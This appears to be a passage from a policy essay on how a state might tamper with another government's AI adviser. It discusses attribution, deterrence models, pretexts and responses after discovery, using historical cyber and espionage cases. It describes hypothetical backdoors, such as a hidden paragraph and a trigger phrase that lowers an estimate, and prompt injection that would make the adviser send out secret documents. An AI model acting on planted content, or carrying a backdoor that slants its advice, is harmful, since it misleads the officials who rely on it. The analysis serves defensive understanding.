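Suppose ministers think there is a 40 per cent chance that the exercise is cover for an attack. They ask the adviser whether the neighbour's latest troop movements are threatening. An uncompromised adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. But ministers suspect that the adviser has been compromised, in which case it would always give the answer its sponsor wanted.

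| What ministers believe about the adviser | Chance of attack after it reports a harmless exercise | Chance of attack after it warns of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tampered with it | 14% | 73% |
| 30% chance that the neighbour has made it always reassuring | 25% | 73% |
| 30% chance of tampering, equally likely in either direction | 21% | 62% |

If the neighbour is the only suspect, ministers can discount reassurances and still take warnings at full value, because the neighbour would not have planted a warning. If the sponsor might instead be a third state that wants a war, ministers have to discount warnings too, even accurate ones.

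Weak attribution also makes it harder for the neighbour to prove that it is peaceful. The neighbour might make a real sacrifice by pulling back a tank brigade, but ministers might hear of this only through an adviser they no longer trust. Angleton's suspicions similarly led the CIA to doubt genuine defectors.

Such distrust can outlast the tampering. Hamre described a hacker who changes every tenth number in the Pentagon's telephone directory. Staff would need days to work out what was wrong, and would then have to compare the data with old tapes before trusting it again. Comparing a poisoned model with an older version may not help, because the older version may be poisoned too.

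The two governments could use channels that bypass the adviser. The neighbour could invite foreign officers to watch the exercise, or its president could telephone the prime minister. These channels help only if ministers hear from the officers and the president directly, rather than through a summary by the same AI adviser.

### An advantage that the attacker cannot show

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, examine a far more dangerous case, in which one state hacks the systems that carry another's nuclear warnings and launch orders. They conclude that such operations are "better for winning than warning". A state can display its nuclear missiles without making them less useful, since the other side has little defence against them, but it cannot display a hacking operation, because the target would repair the weakness.

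An example shows why this can prevent a settlement. Two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. Both think the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The attacker would accept any share above 30 rather than fight, and the target any share above 50, so a deal is possible. The attacker then secretly disables some of the target's weapons, which raises its own chance of winning to 70 per cent. It now wants at least 60. The target doesn't know this and still wants at least 50, so no division of the territory satisfies both. The attacker could explain its new demand only by revealing the operation, and the target would then repair its weapons.

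Other writers had worried mostly about attacks that the target notices, because the target might fire its missiles before it lost them. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that this is a danger, but suggest that a target that discovers its weakness might also compromise. A target unaware of the attack has no reason to reconsider.

Gartzke and Lindsay's evidence shows that such attacks are plausible, but not that they have caused a crisis. American nuclear warning centres have received false alarms from faulty computer parts and from a training tape loaded by mistake. Papers that an East German intelligence officer obtained describe an alleged American programme, Canopy Wing, that included using computer-simulated voices to replace orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay also mention an Israeli wargame in which a regional conflict with cyberattacks nearly led to a clash between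 the United States and Russia. Lindsay (2019) warns of confusion and miscalculation in a nuclear crisis, but stresses that gaining covert control of such systems is difficult.

A slanted adviser creates a similar gap between what the two sides believe, though it disables no weapons. The neighbour expects ministers to leave the reserves at home, and ministers think they can safely do so. If an official discovers the hidden paragraph the night before the exercise, ministers may mobilise the reserves by morning. A neighbour that had planted nothing and planned no attack would see a sudden mobilisation with no apparent cause and might prepare for war in response.

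### Claiming responsibility

A covert operation can put pressure on another government only if that government believes the threat behind it. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, distinguish secrecy during an operation, which is nearly always necessary, from secrecy afterwards about who did it, which is a political choice. A state that wants information usually stays silent, because it could lose access and would gain nothing by claiming responsibility. A state that wants to coerce has more reason to claim responsibility, since a past attack shows that it could carry out another. It can make the claim publicly to build a reputation, or privately so that the victim can give in without domestic pressure to retaliate.

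Secrecy can also help a state that wants to influence events. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, a summary of a 2018 article he co-wrote, Perkoski applies the argument to Russian interference in the 2016 American election. He thinks Moscow had little to gain from claiming responsibility, and that doubt about its role made a firm American response harder. The same would be true of a state that slanted an adviser's estimates.

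If the neighbour did want to use its tampering as a threat, it could privately tell ministers to type a certain phrase and watch the estimate fall. This would prove that it knew about the backdoor, but the ministry would stop using the model the same day. The neighbour could claim to control other advisers too, and ministers would have no quick way to check.

Stolen information remains useful to the attacker after the victim discovers the theft. In 2014 the hackers who broke into Sony Pictures used stolen emails and records to press the company not to release a film about North Korea's leader. They called themselves the "Guardians of Peace" and never had to say which state, if any, they worked for. An attacker who used an injected prompt to make an AI adviser send out secret documents could threaten ministers in the same way.

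A state could also falsely claim to have tampered with an adviser. Ministers would find this hard to disprove, and a single message might lead them to stop using a sound adviser. A specific claim is easier to test. According to Harris's *Pentagon Hacker*, "Analyzer" told a website that he, not one of the Californian boys, had carried out the Solar Sunrise intrusions, and offered to prove it.

Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that the attribution problem is exaggerated where attackers use cyber operations to coerce. A demand gives investigators a clue that silent tampering does not. If ministers receive an order to leave the disputed district, few states besides the neighbour would have reason to send it. But the neighbour can slant an estimate without demanding anything, and a third state could forge a demand in the neighbour's name.

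### Threats that cost nothing to make

Governments also announce how they would respond to an attack. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Trump administration declared in 2018 that it might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) use a game-theoretic model to study whether cheap talk can deter attacks when attribution is weak.

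The defender is either strong or weak at retaliating, and only it knows which. It tells the attacker that it is strong or that it is weak, truthfully or not. The attacker then decides whether to attack. An alarm is more likely after an attack but can also be false. The defender has to decide whether to retaliate.

It helps to start with a simpler game in which both sides know how strong the defender is. An attack sets off the alarm with probability π₁, and a false alarm has probability π₂. The defender gains r by retaliating correctly and loses w by retaliating wrongly. After an alarm, it does equally well by retaliating and by holding back if the probability of an attack is

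β = π₂w / (π₁r + π₂w)

If retaliation would hurt the attacker enough, it chooses exactly this probability of attack. If it attacked more often, the defender would retaliate after every alarm and attacking would no longer be worthwhile, while if it attacked less often, the defender would never retaliate and attacking would be safe. With π₁ at 90 per cent, π₂ at 10 per cent and both r and w at 0.8, the probability of attack is 10 per cent. It rises to 25 per cent if π₂, the false alarm rate, rises to 30 per cent.

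A defender cannot always be honest about its strength when only it knows how strong it is. If attackers believed every claim of strength, a weak defender would often have reason to make one. But the claims can still carry some information if a strong defender always claims strength and a weak one does so only sometimes. In one example from *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), the working version of the paper, the probability of attack is then about 72 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in an equilibrium where the attacker ignores the claims.

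In another example, signalling raises the probability of attack from 26 to 73 per cent, yet the defender does slightly better. Its average loss falls from 0.260 to 0.249, where an unanswered attack counts as a loss of 1. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whether or not there is an alarm, so the attacker expects punishment even if it does nothing and has little reason to hold back. By the paper's formula, it attacks 96 per cent of the time after such a claim, which means the defender's retaliation is nearly always correct. A strong defender gains because it retaliates effectively, while a weak one is worse off.

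The result depends on the defender gaining something by retaliating, which is doubtful in a border crisis because retaliation could start the war that ministers want to prevent. The model also has several equilibria for some parameter values and does not predict which one the two sides will reach. But the result is an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that punishing innocent states weakens deterrence.

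A government's claim that it can identify attackers may also lack credibility. In 2012 Panetta, the American defence secretary, warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them, but he would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true. The detailed 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers was more convincing because it risked exposing American sources. The Stimson Center (2025) considers cyber deterrence mainly a question of political resolve and urges governments to signal more clearly. That advice is hard to follow when a government does not know which state to signal to.

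### Accusations and pretexts

Suppose ministers wrongly and publicly accuse the neighbour of planting the hidden paragraph. The neighbour knows it is innocent, but it does not know whether the accusation is an honest mistake or an excuse for war. Germany invented such an excuse on 31 August 1939 by having SS men stage an attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz and blaming Poland. German forces invaded Poland the next morning.

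A frightened neighbour might reinforce the border, and ministers might take this as confirmation of its guilt. A third state that wanted a war could try to cause this by planting the paragraph, adding clues that implicated the neighbour and making sure somebody found it.

Even a government with good intelligence may fail to convince others if it cannot show its evidence. On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. They published no proof, and a journalist at a State Department briefing reminded the spokesman of the false claims about Iraq's weapons. Russia invaded three weeks later, but no film matching the description is publicly known. Outsiders cannot tell whether the accusation made Russia drop the plan or the plan never got far.

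To prove tampering with an AI adviser, ministers might have to publish the question they asked, the document the model read and its answer. This would reveal what they were worried about and how much they relied on the model. The neighbour could still reply that language models often make mistakes.

A private inquiry carries less risk. In April 1999 American investigators went to Moscow to ask for help with the Moonlight Maze intrusions, treating them as an ordinary crime. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, a Russian general produced useful computer logs, and then the Russians stopped cooperating. The change gave the investigators another clue, though not proof, about who was responsible. Asking privately also lets an innocent government help and a guilty one stop without a public defeat. But it also shows a guilty government how much the investigators know.

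### Moves after discovery

A government that discovers a spy does not have to arrest him at once. During the Second World War, British intelligence used German agents it controlled in Britain to send false reports about where the Allies would land in 1944. It could do this because Germany was waiting for the agents' reports. Each way of handling a known spy gives his sponsor different information, and only some of these ways have a counterpart for an AI adviser.

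| Move | What the sponsor of a spy may learn | Counterpart for an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Watch in secret | Nothing, unless it notices the surveillance | Run a copy apart from real work and record any new attempts to influence it |
| Feed false material | A false picture, or signs that its spy has been caught | Possible if the tampering makes the adviser send data out |
| Arrest the spy or expel his handler | That the government knows, and how seriously it takes the matter | None in the model itself; the government must find the operator |
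| Exchange the spy | That the government is willing to bargain | None, since the sponsor has no reason to want the model back |
| End the spy's access quietly | That something has changed, once the reports stop | Replace the model or block the page; the sponsor may not notice for months |

The Solar Sunrise investigators used the second of these moves. While the trace continued, they secretly kept the intruders out of new sites, steered them towards sites they had already broken into and gave them worthless files to download. This worked because the intruders kept coming back for data. A state that has only slanted an estimate does not have to come back.

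Ministers could still deceive the neighbour by pretending to believe the estimate, describing the exercise as routine while secretly preparing the reserves. This might help them win a war, but it could also cause one, because the neighbour might invade thinking the border was undefended. If ministers want to prevent an invasion, they should let the neighbour see the reserves. Mobilising is a costly signal in Fearon's sense, and ministers can send it without accusing anyone or knowing who tampered with the adviser. They would need to make clear that the reserves were there to defend the border, since an innocent neighbour might otherwise expect an attack.

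### When ambiguity keeps the peace

Uncertainty about responsibility can also calm a crisis. Like Cormac and Aldrich, the political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes keep each other's covert operations quiet to avoid escalation. In the Korean War, one of his main cases, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials learned of this but kept it quiet, partly because the public might have demanded a wider war against the Soviet Union.

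Carson's argument fits Fearon's account of tied hands. A prime minister who publicly accuses the neighbour may lose support if she then does nothing, so the accusation makes it harder for her to back down. If she stays silent, she can still choose to back down.

But American officials in Korea knew they were fighting Soviet pilots. They could keep the secret, and Moscow could see that they were keeping it. Ministers who do not know who slanted their adviser's advice cannot reach a similar silent understanding with the sponsor. The sponsor cannot tell whether they are showing restraint or have failed to notice anything.

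Ministers could still use the public's uncertainty by announcing a software fault, withdrawing the adviser and calling up the reserves as a precaution. This would avoid accusing a neighbour that might be innocent. If the neighbour was guilty, it would see that the estimate had not prevented the call-up, but it might also conclude that it could try again without a penalty.
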